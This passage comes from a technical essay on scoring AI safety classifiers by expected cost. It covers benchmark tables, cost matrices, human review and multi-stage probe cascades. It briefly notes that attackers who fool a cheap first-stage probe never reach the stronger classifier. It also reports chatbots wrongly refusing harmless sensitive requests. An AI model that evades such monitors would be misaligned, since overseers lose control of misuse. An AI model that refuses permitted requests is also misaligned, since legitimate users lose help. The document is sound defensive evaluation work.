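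The survey is weaker evidence on how rarely researchers use expected cost. A second, stronger language model checked the papers with binary classifiers, but people spot-checked only a handful. The first model had instructions to look for net cost, net benefit and the Brier score, but the list of metric names allowed in its final summary included none of them. This omission doesn't affect the high figures for accuracy and AUROC.

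### Normalized cost, net benefit and cost curves

A raw expected cost of 0.069 is hard to judge. Ferrer's solution is to divide it by the cost of the better of two trivial policies, flagging nothing and flagging everything. Flagging nothing costs πλ per item, because every harmful item is a miss. Flagging everything costs 1 − π. The normalized cost is therefore

normalized cost = expected cost / min(πλ, 1 − π)

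A normalized cost above 1 means the operator would do better to switch the classifier off and treat every message the same way. In the first example, flagging nothing has an expected cost of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the classifier's normalized cost is 0.069/0.5 = 0.14.

Ferrer also shows that prevalence and the cost ratio affect the ranking only through one number:

α = πλ / (1 − π)

Dividing expected cost by 1 − π, the share of messages that are harmless, gives the false-alarm rate plus α times the miss rate, where α is the cost of missing every harmful message divided by the cost of flagging every harmless one. Expected cost therefore produces almost the same ranking of classifiers when 1% of messages are harmful and a miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm (λ = 10) as when 10% are harmful and the two errors cost the same (λ = 1), because α is 0.10 in the first case and 0.11 in the second.

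Medical researchers use a close relative called net benefit. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in 2006 as part of decision curve analysis, which *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains. A doctor names the lowest probability of disease at which treatment would be worthwhile. If that probability is 1/11, the doctor is accepting up to ten unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so λ is 10. In the terms used here,

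net benefit = π × recall − (1 − π) × false-alarm rate / λ

Net benefit equals π − expected cost / λ, so both measures rank classifiers in the same order at any given prevalence and λ. Net benefit is measured in hits rather than false alarms. With λ = 10, P's 444 hits and 38 false alarms are equivalent to 444 − 3.8, or about 440 hits with no false alarms. R's results are equivalent to about 433. Flagging nothing has a net benefit of 0. The usual chart compares each model's net benefit with that of treating no patients and treating all patients, over a range of thresholds.

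Net benefit can show which model is better when other metrics can't. *Decision curve analysis* describes a comparison of two models that predict prostate cancer. One had the higher AUROC, 0.67 against 0.61, but was less well calibrated. A doctor can't tell from those two facts which model to use, whereas net benefit reflects how discrimination and calibration together affect decisions.

*Cost Curves* (Drummond and Holte, 2005) plots expected cost for every combination of prevalence and λ on one graph. The horizontal axis is α / (1 + α), which runs from 0 to 1 and equals the prevalence when λ is 1. Each classifier at a fixed threshold is a straight line from its false-alarm rate on the left to its miss rate on the right. At any point on the axis, the classifier with the lowest line has the lowest expected cost. Two diagonal lines show the expected cost of flagging nothing and of flagging everything.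 A classifier is worth using only where its line is below both, which Drummond and Holte call its operating range.

In one of their examples, a very simple rule and a full decision tree predict whether applicants in a Japanese dataset got credit. The two have equal error rates when 44.5% of applications are positive, which is also the share in the dataset. Comparing error rates on that dataset would therefore show no difference, even though the tree is better when positives are rarer and the simple rule is better when they are more common.

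### Averages over many cost ratios

An operator who can't choose a single λ can average the cost over many values. The Brier score and log loss, two alternatives to AUROC, are both averages of this kind.

As in Hand's analysis, let a false alarm cost c and a miss cost 1 − c, and suppose that the operator always uses the matching threshold, c. A harmful message with a score of s is missed whenever c is above s. Adding up the cost 1 − c over all those values gives (1 − s)²/2. A harmless message is flagged whenever c is at or below s, and adding up c over those values gives s²/2. The average cost is therefore half the squared error of the score, which makes the Brier score twice the average cost when every c from 0 to 1 is equally likely. (Flores and colleagues leave out the factor of 2, which has no effect on rankings.)

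The weights suit few harm classifiers. Half of the weight falls on values of c above 0.5, where a false alarm is worse than a miss. Only about 8% falls where a miss is 10 to 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and less than 1% where it is more than 100 times as bad. In 2017, Assel and colleagues made the same objection to using the Brier score in medicine, arguing that it gives weight to values of c that no clinician would consider. Flores and colleagues respond by averaging only over a plausible range of c.

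Log loss divides the cost at each c by c(1 − c) before summing. This gives equal weight to every tenfold range of λ, so the range from 100 to 1,000 counts as much as the range from 1 to 10. A harmful message scored at 0.01 has a squared error of 0.98 and a log loss of 4.6. One scored at 0.0001 has a squared error of 0.9998 and a log loss of 9.2. If λ is 1,000, the first message would be flagged and the second would not, so log loss is much better than squared error at detecting the kind of error that matters for catastrophic misuse.

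Other familiar metrics fit the same scheme. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, express accuracy, AUROC and the Brier score as expected losses that depend on how the operator chooses a threshold. *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty* derives log loss, squared error and the plain error rate from a single family of assumptions about uncertain costs. A tester who chooses one of these metrics is in effect choosing a set of weights on λ, knowingly or not.

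### Ferrer's argument against F1

Ferrer's 2022 paper argues that expected cost should replace F1 altogether. One minus F1 can be written as

1 − F1 = (misses + false alarms) / (harmful items + flags)

The numerator is the total cost with λ = 1. The denominator includes the number of flags, right or wrong. So if two classifiers have the same total cost, F1 is higher for the one that flags more.

In one of Ferrer's examples, 500 items are positive, 500 are negative, and every classifier makes 250 errors. F1 is 0.80 if all the errors are false alarms and 0.67 if they are all misses. Someone who worries about misses may like that result, but Ferrer argues that they should explicitly assign misses a higher cost instead of using a metric that rewards flagging itself.

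A second example has 100 positive items and 900 negative ones. A classifier with 10 misses and 90 false alarms makes 100 errors, as many as one that flags nothing. Its normalized cost with λ = 1 is therefore 1, yet its F1 is 0.64, well above the 0.18 for flagging everything. If a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm, the normalized cost falls to 0.55, and the classifier is clearly useful. F1 stays at 0.64, so it doesn't show the operator that the classifier's value depends on the relative cost of a miss.

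Ferrer has a similar complaint about the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely a classifier's decisions correlate with the truth. On the same balanced set, a classifier that makes 125 errors of each kind has an MCC of 0.50, while one that makes 250 errors of a single kind has an MCC of 0.58, although both make the same total number of errors.

Ferrer (2025) repeats the case in *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes* and calls expected cost an all-purpose metric. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends it for all classification tasks. It also rejects AUROC and error rates at a fixed operating point when the product delivers a yes-or-no decision, because the tester picks the threshold on the test data, which a deployed system can't do. That objection applies to recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, though a tester can avoid the problem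 by choosing the threshold on separate data.

There is some precedent for a whole field adopting expected cost. Researchers in speaker and language recognition have long used it, and the US standards agency NIST uses it in the regular evaluations it organizes for the field. In cybersecurity, *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* (2024) proposes a cost-based score for detectors because F1 doesn't account for the different consequences of misses and false alarms. The score runs from 0 to infinity, and the paper acknowledges that its value means little in itself.

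### Replies to the argument

Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025) come closest to a reply in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*. They agree that the goal is usually to minimize total cost, but list four difficulties. The costs may be hard to estimate. The total depends on the dataset, so results from different datasets aren't comparable. The classifier with the lowest total cost in testing may not have the lowest in use. And the cost of an error often depends on the individual item.

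The second and third difficulties are partly solvable. Ferrer's formula keeps the error rates separate from prevalence, so a tester can replace the test set's prevalence with the prevalence expected in deployment. This works only if the error rates stay about the same in deployment.

The last difficulty is more serious for a harm classifier. One missed biology message might ask for information found in any textbook, while another might ask for the final step of a dangerous procedure. Both count as one miss, and an average cost per miss is accurate only if the classifier misses both kinds at about the same rate. The formula overstates the cost of a classifier that misses mostly trivial requests and understates the cost of one that misses mostly expert requests. F1, accuracy and AUROC have the same defect, so this isn't a reason to prefer them.

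Lombardo and colleagues propose weighted accuracy, which counts each harmful item λ times as much as each harmless one. It ranks classifiers exactly as expected cost does at a given prevalence and λ, but a useless classifier can still score high on its scale from 0 to 1. Over the three labels in the invented example, with λ = 10, P scores 98.3%, R 98.0% and flagging nothing 85.5%. The normalized costs are 0.12 for P, 0.14 for R and 1 for flagging nothing, so a useless classifier is much harder to mistake for a decent one.

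A broader objection is that no single metric suits every purpose. In *Selecting a classification performance measure*, Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024) argue that the measure must match the aim of the classification. Expected cost can suit many aims if the weights on each type of error are changed, but it assumes that each decision is independent of the others. If a company can act on only 500 flags a day, flagging one message can prevent it from acting on another, and a simple weight per error no longer describes the problem. Drummond and Holte argue that any single number loses information because a classifier has two error rates. This applies to expected cost at one value of λ as much as to accuracy.

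### The Safety-Flag benchmark

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) applies the expected-cost formula to models that moderate content. The benchmark takes 198 to 200 items from each of seven existing safety datasets. The items, about half of them harmful, include prompts, conversations, descriptions of immoral acts and statements about social groups. Every model answers the same question about each item, namely whether to flag it and with how much confidence. Two AI models from different companies relabelled 150 items as a check, and both agreed closely with the original labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.89 and 0.87).

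Hu tested six general-purpose open models and ranked five of them by macro-F1, which here appears to average the F1 scores for harmful and harmless items rather than scores across domains. The sixth, Qwen2.5-32B, had the highest score of all, but Hu did not rank it because it ran only once and at mixed numerical precision. Hu also included two OpenAI models and a small reasoning model as unranked reference points.

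| Model | Macro-F1 | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.824 | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.793 | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.733 | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.639 | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.443 | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (unranked) | 0.863 | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| gpt-5.4-mini (reference) | 0.853 | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| gpt-4.1-mini (reference) | 0.843 | 5.7% | 24.9% |

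Llama and OLMo make opposite kinds of errors. Llama flagged a harmless post about coming out to one's parents, while OLMo let through a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. OLMo had the lowest calibration error of the five ranked models despite having by far the highest miss rate. This illustrates a point Ferrer and Ramos argue in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, that calibration metrics are useful for diagnosing a system but not for judging its performance.

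Hu then calculated which of the six general-purpose models is cheapest at five levels of prevalence and three cost ratios:

| λ | 1% harmful | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OLMo | OLMo | OLMo | Qwen-32B | Qwen-32B |
| 5 | OLMo | Qwen-32B | Qwen-32B | Qwen-32B | Qwen-32B |
| 10 | OLMo | Qwen-32B | Qwen-32B | Qwen-32B | Gemma |

OLMo ranks fourth of five on macro-F1, but it has the lowest expected cost of the six when 1% of items are harmful, at all three cost ratios. This is because, with 99 harmless items for every harmful one, false alarms account for most of the expected cost, and OLMo raises the fewest. Hu concludes that no moderator is best in every deployment and that OLMo is preferable when harmful content is rare.

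### Is OLMo really the cheapest?

The arithmetic behind the map is correct, but the map leaves out the two trivial policies. At a prevalence of 1%, the costs per 1,000 messages are:

| Cost at 1% prevalence, in false alarms | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging nothing | 10 | 100 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 59 | 81 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 98 | 115 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 102 | 151 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 185 | 193 |

With λ = 1, OLMo's expected cost is ten times that of flagging nothing. With λ = 10, it is still about 50% higher. At this prevalence, OLMo beats flagging nothing only when λ is above about 21, but Qwen2.5-32B has a lower expected cost than OLMo once λ is above about 19, so OLMo is never the best choice. The same is true at every other prevalence, because the comparison depends only on α. OLMo beats flagging nothing only when α is above 0.214, and it beats Qwen2.5-32B only when α is below 0.194.

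OLMo also has higher false-alarm and miss rates than gpt-4.1-mini, so gpt-4.1-mini has a lower expected cost at any prevalence and any λ. Hu's map does not include gpt-4.1-mini. Llama Guard 3, a dedicated guard model, had a false-alarm rate of 4.8% and a miss rate of 34.5% on six of the seven datasets, while OLMo averaged about 11% and 50% on the same six.

Adding the trivial policies and the two OpenAI models changes 10 of the 15 cells:

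| λ | 1% harmful | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flag nothing | Flag nothing | gpt-4.1-mini | gpt-4.1-mini | Qwen-32B |
| 5 | Flag nothing | gpt-4.1-mini | gpt-4.1-mini | Qwen-32B | Qwen-32B |
| 10 | gpt-4.1-mini | gpt-4.1-mini | Qwen-32B | Qwen-32B | Flag everything |

Flagging everything beats Gemma in the only cell Gemma had won, though the margin (0.511 to 0.500) could easily be due to chance with about 700 harmful items. OLMo no longer wins any cells.

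Hu's general point still holds for a different pair of models, which macro-F1 and expected cost rank in opposite orders. Qwen2.5-32B has a higher macro-F1 than gpt-4.1-mini (0.863 to 0.843), but when 5% of messages are harmful and λ is 5, it also has a higher expected cost (198 to 116 per 1,000 messages). Both models have a lower expected cost than flagging nothing, which comes to 250.

These costs are only as reliable as the error rates, and OLMo's error rates depend heavily on the wording of the question. When Hu repeated the test on three datasets with the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" swapped, OLMo's average false-alarm rate rose from about 6% to 36%. The harmless items are also harder to classify than most real messages, since one dataset consists of safe prompts written to look dangerous. On easier traffic, false-alarm rates would probably be lower, and flagging nothing would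 less often be the best option.

The map also uses each model's default decisions at every value of λ. An operator with λ = 10 would normally lower the threshold, and one with λ = 1 and very rare harm would raise it until the model flagged almost nothing. Ferrer notes that a classifier with a well-chosen threshold should never have a normalized cost above 1, so OLMo's value of 10 at 1% prevalence and λ = 1 suggests a badly chosen threshold as well as a weak model. Hu has published the open models' confidence scores for every item, so anyone can redraw the map using the thresholds that minimize those models' expected cost.

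## What the system does with a flag

Expected cost gives each error a weight, but the right weight depends on what happens after the flag. Suppose a classifier labels a request for malware as biology. The wrong label makes no difference if the company blocks every flagged message, but it matters a lot if a biology flag leads to an account ban and a cyber flag to a warning. Choosing a metric therefore has to start with the action, which determines which errors matter and whether their effects can simply be added together.

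### Any flag blocks the message

An invented test set of 1,000 messages has 100 that are harmful in biology, 100 that are harmful in cyber and 800 that are harmless. Classifier Y flags all 200 harmful messages and none of the harmless ones, but it labels 30 of the cyber messages as biology. Each of those 30 messages counts as two label errors, a miss for cyber and a false alarm for biology, for a total of 60. Classifier Z never confuses the two domains, but it raises no flag on 20 of the cyber messages.

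| | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 60 | 20 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Exact match | 97% | 98% |
| Harmful messages let through | 0 | 20 |

Z is better on macro-F1, micro-F1, Hamming loss and exact match. But if any flag blocks the message, Y makes no errors, and Z lets 20 dangerous requests through. Only the any-harm decision matters to this operator, so a tester should reduce each message's labels to a single flag before counting errors. Hu did this for Safety-Flag, merging all 14 harm categories in BeaverTails, one of its seven source datasets, into one "flag" class.

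Per-label figures can also make a blocking system look better than it is. Suppose any of 13 labels can trigger a block, and each has a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the false alarms are independent, the any-harm false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.99¹³, so the system blocks about 12% of harmless messages.

A flagged request isn't always refused, and this changes the cost ratio, λ. Anthropic passes many requests flagged on Claude Fable 5 to a weaker Opus model, which should give a helpful answer to most of the legitimate ones, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Suppose a miss does 100 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, and a fallback answer loses only a fifth of the value that a refusal would. The harm from a false alarm then falls from 1 to 0.2, λ rises from 100 to 500, and the best threshold falls from about 1% to 0.2%, so the company should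 flag requests much more readily with the same classifier. (This ignores any help the weaker model gives malicious users.) Professional biology researchers would presumably lose much more from a fallback, though, and Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable 5 for their work.

### Each domain triggers its own response

Many companies respond differently to different harms. Anthropic runs a suicide and self-harm classifier on Claude.ai, and when it fires, a banner directs the user to a helpline, a trained professional or local resources. Banning the user or switching them to a weaker model would be a much worse response.

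Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* shows how much a wrong label can matter. On Opus 5.5, a cyber flag hands the request to Opus 4.8, while flags for biology or for the development of frontier language models hand it to Opus 5. Anthropic blocks outright any attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning. Confusing biology with language-model development changes almost nothing, because the fallback model and the billing rule are the same for both. A cyber request mislabeled as biology, however, goes to Opus 5, which is more capable than Opus 4.8, although Opus 5's own cyber classifiers might catch it. The wrong label can also affect the bill, because Anthropic's charge for an early refusal depends on the category.

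A cost matrix can express such differences, with a row for each kind of content and a column for each response. The values below are invented, and a value of 1 is as bad as one unnecessary crisis banner.

| True content | No response | Crisis banner | Account ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| Self-harm | 40 | 0 | 200 |
| Cyberattack | 60 | 61 | 0 |

To score a classifier, a tester multiplies the number of messages in each cell by that cell's weight, adds up the results and divides by the total number of messages.

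Showing a crisis banner to an attacker has a loss of 61, which is 60 for the missed attack plus 1 for the unnecessary banner. If the losses for every confusion added up this way, the operator could give each label its own λ instead of using a matrix. But banning a user who needs crisis support has a loss of 200 here, much more than the 40 for the missing banner plus the 50 for an undeserved ban, because losing access during a crisis may be worse than the two mistakes separately.

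Suppose three classifiers each handle 10 messages wrongly, in different ways:

| Mistake on 10 messages | Wrong labels | Any-harm misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans users who need crisis support | 20 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Shows attackers a crisis banner | 20 | 0 | 610 |
| Raises no flag on self-harm | 10 | 10 | 400 |

The last classifier ranks lowest on the any-harm decision because it is the only one with misses, but it ranks best of the three by cost.

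The matrix also determines the best response to a single message. If a message has a 30% chance of being harmless, a 30% chance of being about self-harm and a 40% chance of being a cyberattack, the expected loss is 36 for no response, about 25 for a banner and 75 for a ban. The banner has the lowest expected loss, even though cyberattack is the most likely category.

The operator can keep the matrix small by using one column for each response and merging categories that lead to the same response and are about equally serious. OpenAI's three self-harm categories, for example, could share one row if all three led to the same banner. The matrix above needs only six values besides the zeros. A matrix covering every possible confusion among 13 categories plus "harmless" would need 182, even with only one category per message.

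### Reviewers can take only K items

If a team of reviewers can read only K messages a day, the natural policy is to send them the K messages with the highest scores. The decisions are then no longer independent, but the fixed number of flags makes the arithmetic simpler. Suppose h messages are harmful and the queue contains TP of them. There are K − TP false alarms and h − TP misses, so the total cost is

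(K − TP) + λ(h − TP) = K + λh − (1 + λ)TP

K, λ and h are the same for every classifier, so the classifier with the most hits in its queue has the lowest cost. Flores and colleagues use this argument to show that precision among the top K (TP / K), recall among the top K (TP / h) and net benefit all rank models identically. The operator doesn't need to know λ, which is a big advantage over expected cost for independent decisions.

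But the operator needs to know K. Suppose a service gets 100,000 messages a day, 1% of them harmful, and could use either U or V, the classifiers whose ROC curves crossed in the earlier example. V has the higher AUROC, but if reviewers can read 1,000 messages a day, they will find about 450 harmful ones with U and 290 with V. If they can read 12,000, they will find about 820 with U and 950 with V.

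Flores and colleagues point out that these metrics make sense only if more than K items deserve action. On a day with 500 review slots and 300 harmful messages, even a perfect classifier has a precision of only 60%. Small benchmarks also can't measure precision at a realistic K. A team that reads 500 of a million messages covers 0.05% of traffic, and the same share of Safety-Flag's roughly 1,400 items is less than one item.

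Flores and colleagues classify the choice of metric by two distinctions. The first is whether the operator can decide on each item separately or has a fixed number of flags, K. The second is whether the operator knows the threshold or K when choosing a model.

| | Separate decisions | Only K flags available |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or K uncertain | Brier score, log loss | AUROC, AUPRC |
| Threshold or K known | Net benefit (accuracy if λ = 1) | Precision or recall among the top K |

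They consider separate decisions with an uncertain threshold the most common situation. That seems right for automatic blocking, but less so for human review, where managers usually know roughly how many cases their staff can handle. The scheme also assumes a single yes-or-no decision, so it doesn't cover systems that respond differently in each domain.

### Uncertain items go to people

Reviewers can also take the messages on which the classifier is least confident and let it decide the rest. The classifier's coverage is the share of messages it decides, and its selective risk is its error rate on those messages. For this to work well, the classifier needs to have low confidence on the messages it gets wrong.

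Hu ranked the items in Safety-Flag by each model's confidence and measured the error rate that remained after removing the least confident ones.

| Error rate on automated items | 100% coverage | 80% coverage | 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

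Sending the least confident half of the items to people cuts Gemma's error rate by more than half, from 0.173 to 0.084. OLMo's falls only from 0.322 to 0.247, because it makes many of its mistakes with high confidence. Qwen2.5-7B has a higher error rate than Gemma when everything is automated, but the two match when people review half of the items. This tie depends on how the reviews are spread across datasets. When Hu removed the least confident half of each dataset, instead of the least confident half overall, Gemma's average error rate was 0.074 and Qwen's was 0.097.

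Calibration error is a poor guide to how useful a model's confidence is for choosing what to review. OLMo has low calibration error, but its confidence is among the least useful. When Hu recalibrated each model by dividing its log-odds by a constant, calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6, but selective risk stayed exactly the same because the order of the items didn't change.

Selective risk has its own gaps. It treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and it ignores the price of the reviews, although no large chatbot company could have people read half of its messages. A better total adds the two:

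total cost = cost of errors on automated items + number of reviews × cost per review

If reviewers are always right, an item is worth escalating when the chance of an error times its cost exceeds the cost of a review.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a small model to decide which moderation cases to send to people. It predicts whether a language model's decision is correct, using the probabilities of the possible answers, the language model's stated confidence, and whether the language model called the case inconclusive. The baselines each use a single signal, such as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers. On a dataset of English texts, the small model sent fewer cases to people than any baseline did for six of the seven language models tested. For GPT-4o mini, it sent 148 cases, while each baseline sent at least 331.

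For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on a dataset of short videos, the choice of metric determined whether the learned router or the best baseline looked better. The baseline was better at telling right decisions from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 75% against 68% and a macro-F1 of 65% against 58%. But Bachar and colleagues report a lower cost for the router, $40 against $51, because it escalated only 20 cases and the baseline escalated 90. They priced a review at about 64% of an error, so escalating a decision saves money on average only when the chance of an error is above about 64%. Only 45 decisions in the test set were wrong, so at least half of the baseline's 90 reviews found nothing to correct.

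The dollar figures overstate the benefit of escalation because the cost formula counts it twice, adding a cost for every error that slips through and subtracting a credit for every error caught. If each error is counted once, the published figures imply that the router still costs less than the baseline, at about $47 against $73, but that never escalating anything to a person would have cost least, at about $42.

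That conclusion depends on how much weight a review is given relative to an error. The figures also imply that the baseline caught about 24 of the 45 errors and the router only 7 or 8. If a review counted less than roughly a quarter as much as an error, the baseline would come out ahead. For catastrophic misuse, where a miss matters vastly more than a few minutes of a reviewer's time, the router's 20 escalations would look like too few.

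### The flag goes to a second classifier

Companies can also send flagged messages to a second classifier that uses more computation. A false alarm in the first stage then uses some extra computation and perhaps causes a short delay, but the user sees a refusal only if the second stage also flags the message. A miss in the first stage is as bad as it would be without a second stage, because the second stage never receives the message. The first stage should therefore have a very low threshold, and its precision hardly matters.

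Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested cheap first stages at Anthropic for detecting requests about biological weapons. One was a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the internal activations that the chatbot computes anyway. If f is the share of harmless messages that the first stage passes on, the computing cost is

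total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

In the paper's illustrative figures, the probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the chatbot, and the strongest second stage uses as much as the chatbot. If the probe sends 5% of harmless messages to the second stage, the chain uses 0.1% + 5% = 5.1% as much compute as the chatbot on those messages, about a twentieth of what running the second stage on all of them would use. In the paper's tests, the best first stages cut compute more than tenfold without significantly reducing the whole system's performance.

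Choosing a first stage by its own accuracy would have led to the wrong choice, because the ranking changed when the whole chain was scored. On its own, the probe did worse than a separate classifier that cost 9% as much as the chatbot. As a first stage, it gave a better trade-off between cost and performance than the smaller separate classifiers, mainly because it costs almost nothing to run.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version, which Anthropic ran on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the probe's flags would have ended in a refusal. The system needed about an eighth of the computation of an earlier two-stage version, but a tester who treated each flag as a final decision would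 conclude that the probe was useless.

Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts to attack the new system, compared with five in 569,000 for the earlier version. The rates are too close and the counts too small to show that the new system is harder to break. The tests are still valuable because an attacker who can reliably fool the weak first stage never reaches the stronger second stage, and the earlier study of low-compute first stages included no attacks aimed at its own classifiers.

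A chain's error rates depend on whether its stages make mistakes on the same messages, so they can't be calculated exactly from the error rates of each stage. Suppose the first stage has a recall of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the second has 95% and 1%, and the system blocks a message only if both flag it. The chain's recall must be between 94% and 95%, but its false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0% to 1%, which is up to 10,000 false alarms per million harmless messages. Measuring the actual rates requires running both stages on the same test items.

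*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) warns about another mistake, which is combining figures from two different policies. A system can send flagged requests to the second stage and block them only if both stages agree, or it can send unflagged requests and block whatever either stage flags. An earlier implementation combined the compute use of the first policy with the detections of the second, so its results didn't correspond to any system that could be run. The paper's own comparison limits every chain to a 5% end-to-end false alarm rate.

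*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that detects cyber misuse using a probe with two thresholds. The probe lets a message through if it scores below the lower threshold and flags it, without consulting a language model, if it scores above the upper one. The language model decides only the cases in between. The combination had a slightly lower error than the language model alone while using it on about 8% of messages, although the error bars were wide. The probe's precision at high scores matters a great deal because a false alarm above the upper threshold reaches the user.

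*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also sends uncertain cases to a stronger model, defining them as the k% of items closest to the median score. This makes sense when about half of the items are positive. If only 1% of messages were harmful, the median message would be harmless and probably easy to classify, and an operator would need to look much higher up the ranking to find the uncertain cases.

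### Matching the metric to the action

Many systems combine several of these actions. For example, a chain of classifiers may end in a block or in a different response for each domain. The tester should then score the final action, since it is the one that affects users, and add the cost of running the earlier steps.

| What happens after a flag | Metric that fits | Common metric that can mislead |
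|---|---|---|
| Any flag blocks the message | Expected cost of the any-harm decision, or its recall under a false-alarm cap | Macro-F1 over domains, exact match |
| Each domain has its own response | Average cost from a cost matrix | F1 on the any-harm decision |
| Reviewers read the top K messages | Precision among the top K | AUROC |
| People decide the uncertain cases | Cost of errors on the automated rest, plus the cost of reviews | Accuracy on all items, calibration error |
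| A second classifier checks the message | Recall, false-alarm rate and computing cost of the whole chain | Precision or F1 of the first stage alone |

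## Whether the costs of misses and false alarms can be stated

Knowing what a flag does still leaves the cost ratio λ open, and there are good reasons to doubt that anyone can set it.

### Objections to setting a price

Nobody knows how much harm a missed weapons query does. If a biological attack would cause $1 trillion of damage, a miss that raises the chance of an attack by one in a billion costs $1,000 on average, and a miss that raises it by one in a million costs $1 million. No feasible experiment could distinguish these two cases. If a wrongful refusal costs $1, λ is 1,000 in the first case and 1 million in the second, so the best threshold is about 0.1% in the first and 0.0001% in the second.

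Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* when they tried to compare the capability levels at which AI companies promise to add safeguards. For each type of attack, they multiplied attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success. For cyberattacks, they started with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024. The other inputs were their own illustrative assumptions. For biology, the harm that worries people most, they judged the evidence "too thin to support a quantitative floor" and gave no figure. The cyber figure is a yearly total, so it doesn't give an operator the cost of a single missed message.

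The harm may also have no sensible upper limit, since an engineered pandemic could kill a large share of humanity. But if λ were infinite, the best threshold, 1 / (1 + λ), would be zero, and a company would have to block every message with any chance of being harmful. Any company that runs a chatbot is therefore treating the harm as finite.

Another objection is that misses and false alarms hurt different people. A missed weapons query endangers strangers, while a false alarm hurts the user who asked. False alarms sometimes hurt the people a classifier should protect. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024) points out that moderation based on toxicity scores has trouble telling racist remarks from posts that describe them, and often penalizes those posts.

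Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, found that attaching a blank image to harmless but sensitive requests raised refusals by 23 to 51 percentage points in three of four commercial chatbots that accept images. For neutral requests, the increase was at most 2 points in three of the four. The extra refusals were a burden mainly for people with innocent questions about topics such as privacy, self-harm and violence.

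A score with a single λ adds up all these harms as if one person bore them. An operator can count errors that affect a particular group more heavily, but then has to choose more weights. F1 and accuracy also add up errors across people, so this objection applies to any single score.

Finally, a company can choose the value of λ that favors its own product. The seller of classifier P could argue that λ is 10, and the seller of R that it is 20. Even an honestly chosen value may be a bad one, because the errors that cost a company money aren't always those that harm the public. *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (2021), an economic analysis of platforms funded by advertising or subscriptions, examines whether such a platform might have an incentive to adopt inaccurate moderation technology.

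The buyer or an independent tester can prevent manipulation of λ by fixing it before seeing the results, or by publishing the cost at many values of λ. Stating λ at least makes it easy to challenge, whereas a seller who leaves it out can manipulate the results just as easily by reporting whichever of micro-F1 and macro-F1 looks better.

### The price that a threshold implies

The main reply to the sceptics is that anyone who sets a threshold has already set a price. If lowering the threshold slightly raises the false-alarm rate by Δf and recall by Δr, expected cost changes by

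(1 − π) × Δf − π × λ × Δr

At the cheapest threshold, a tiny move in either direction makes no difference to the cost, so this change is zero. Δr / Δf is the slope of the ROC curve at that point, which gives

λ = (1 − π) / (π × slope)

Suppose that 0.1% of messages are harmful and the slope is 5. Then λ = 0.999 / (0.001 × 5), or about 200. A million messages would include 1,000 harmful ones. Raising the false-alarm rate by 0.1 percentage points would add 999 false alarms. Because the slope is 5, recall would rise by 0.5 percentage points, which would catch 5 more harmful messages. An operator who stops at this threshold is accepting up to about 200 false alarms for each additional harmful message caught.

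Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* shows that the same relation also gives the best threshold when the error costs and the ratio of harmless to harmful items are known. If harmless items outnumber harmful ones by five to one and a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold is where the ROC curve has a slope of 1/5. If the two errors cost the same, it is where the slope is 5.

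An operator who chooses a stricter setting simply because misses are worse than false alarms may not realize how much worse they must be to justify the choice. In the tests by Harsh and colleagues, Qwen Guard had two settings, one counting "controversial" as safe and the other as unsafe, and the slope between them is about 0.95. If 1% of a service's messages were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the stricter setting would be worth choosing only if a miss were at least 104 times as bad as a false alarm.

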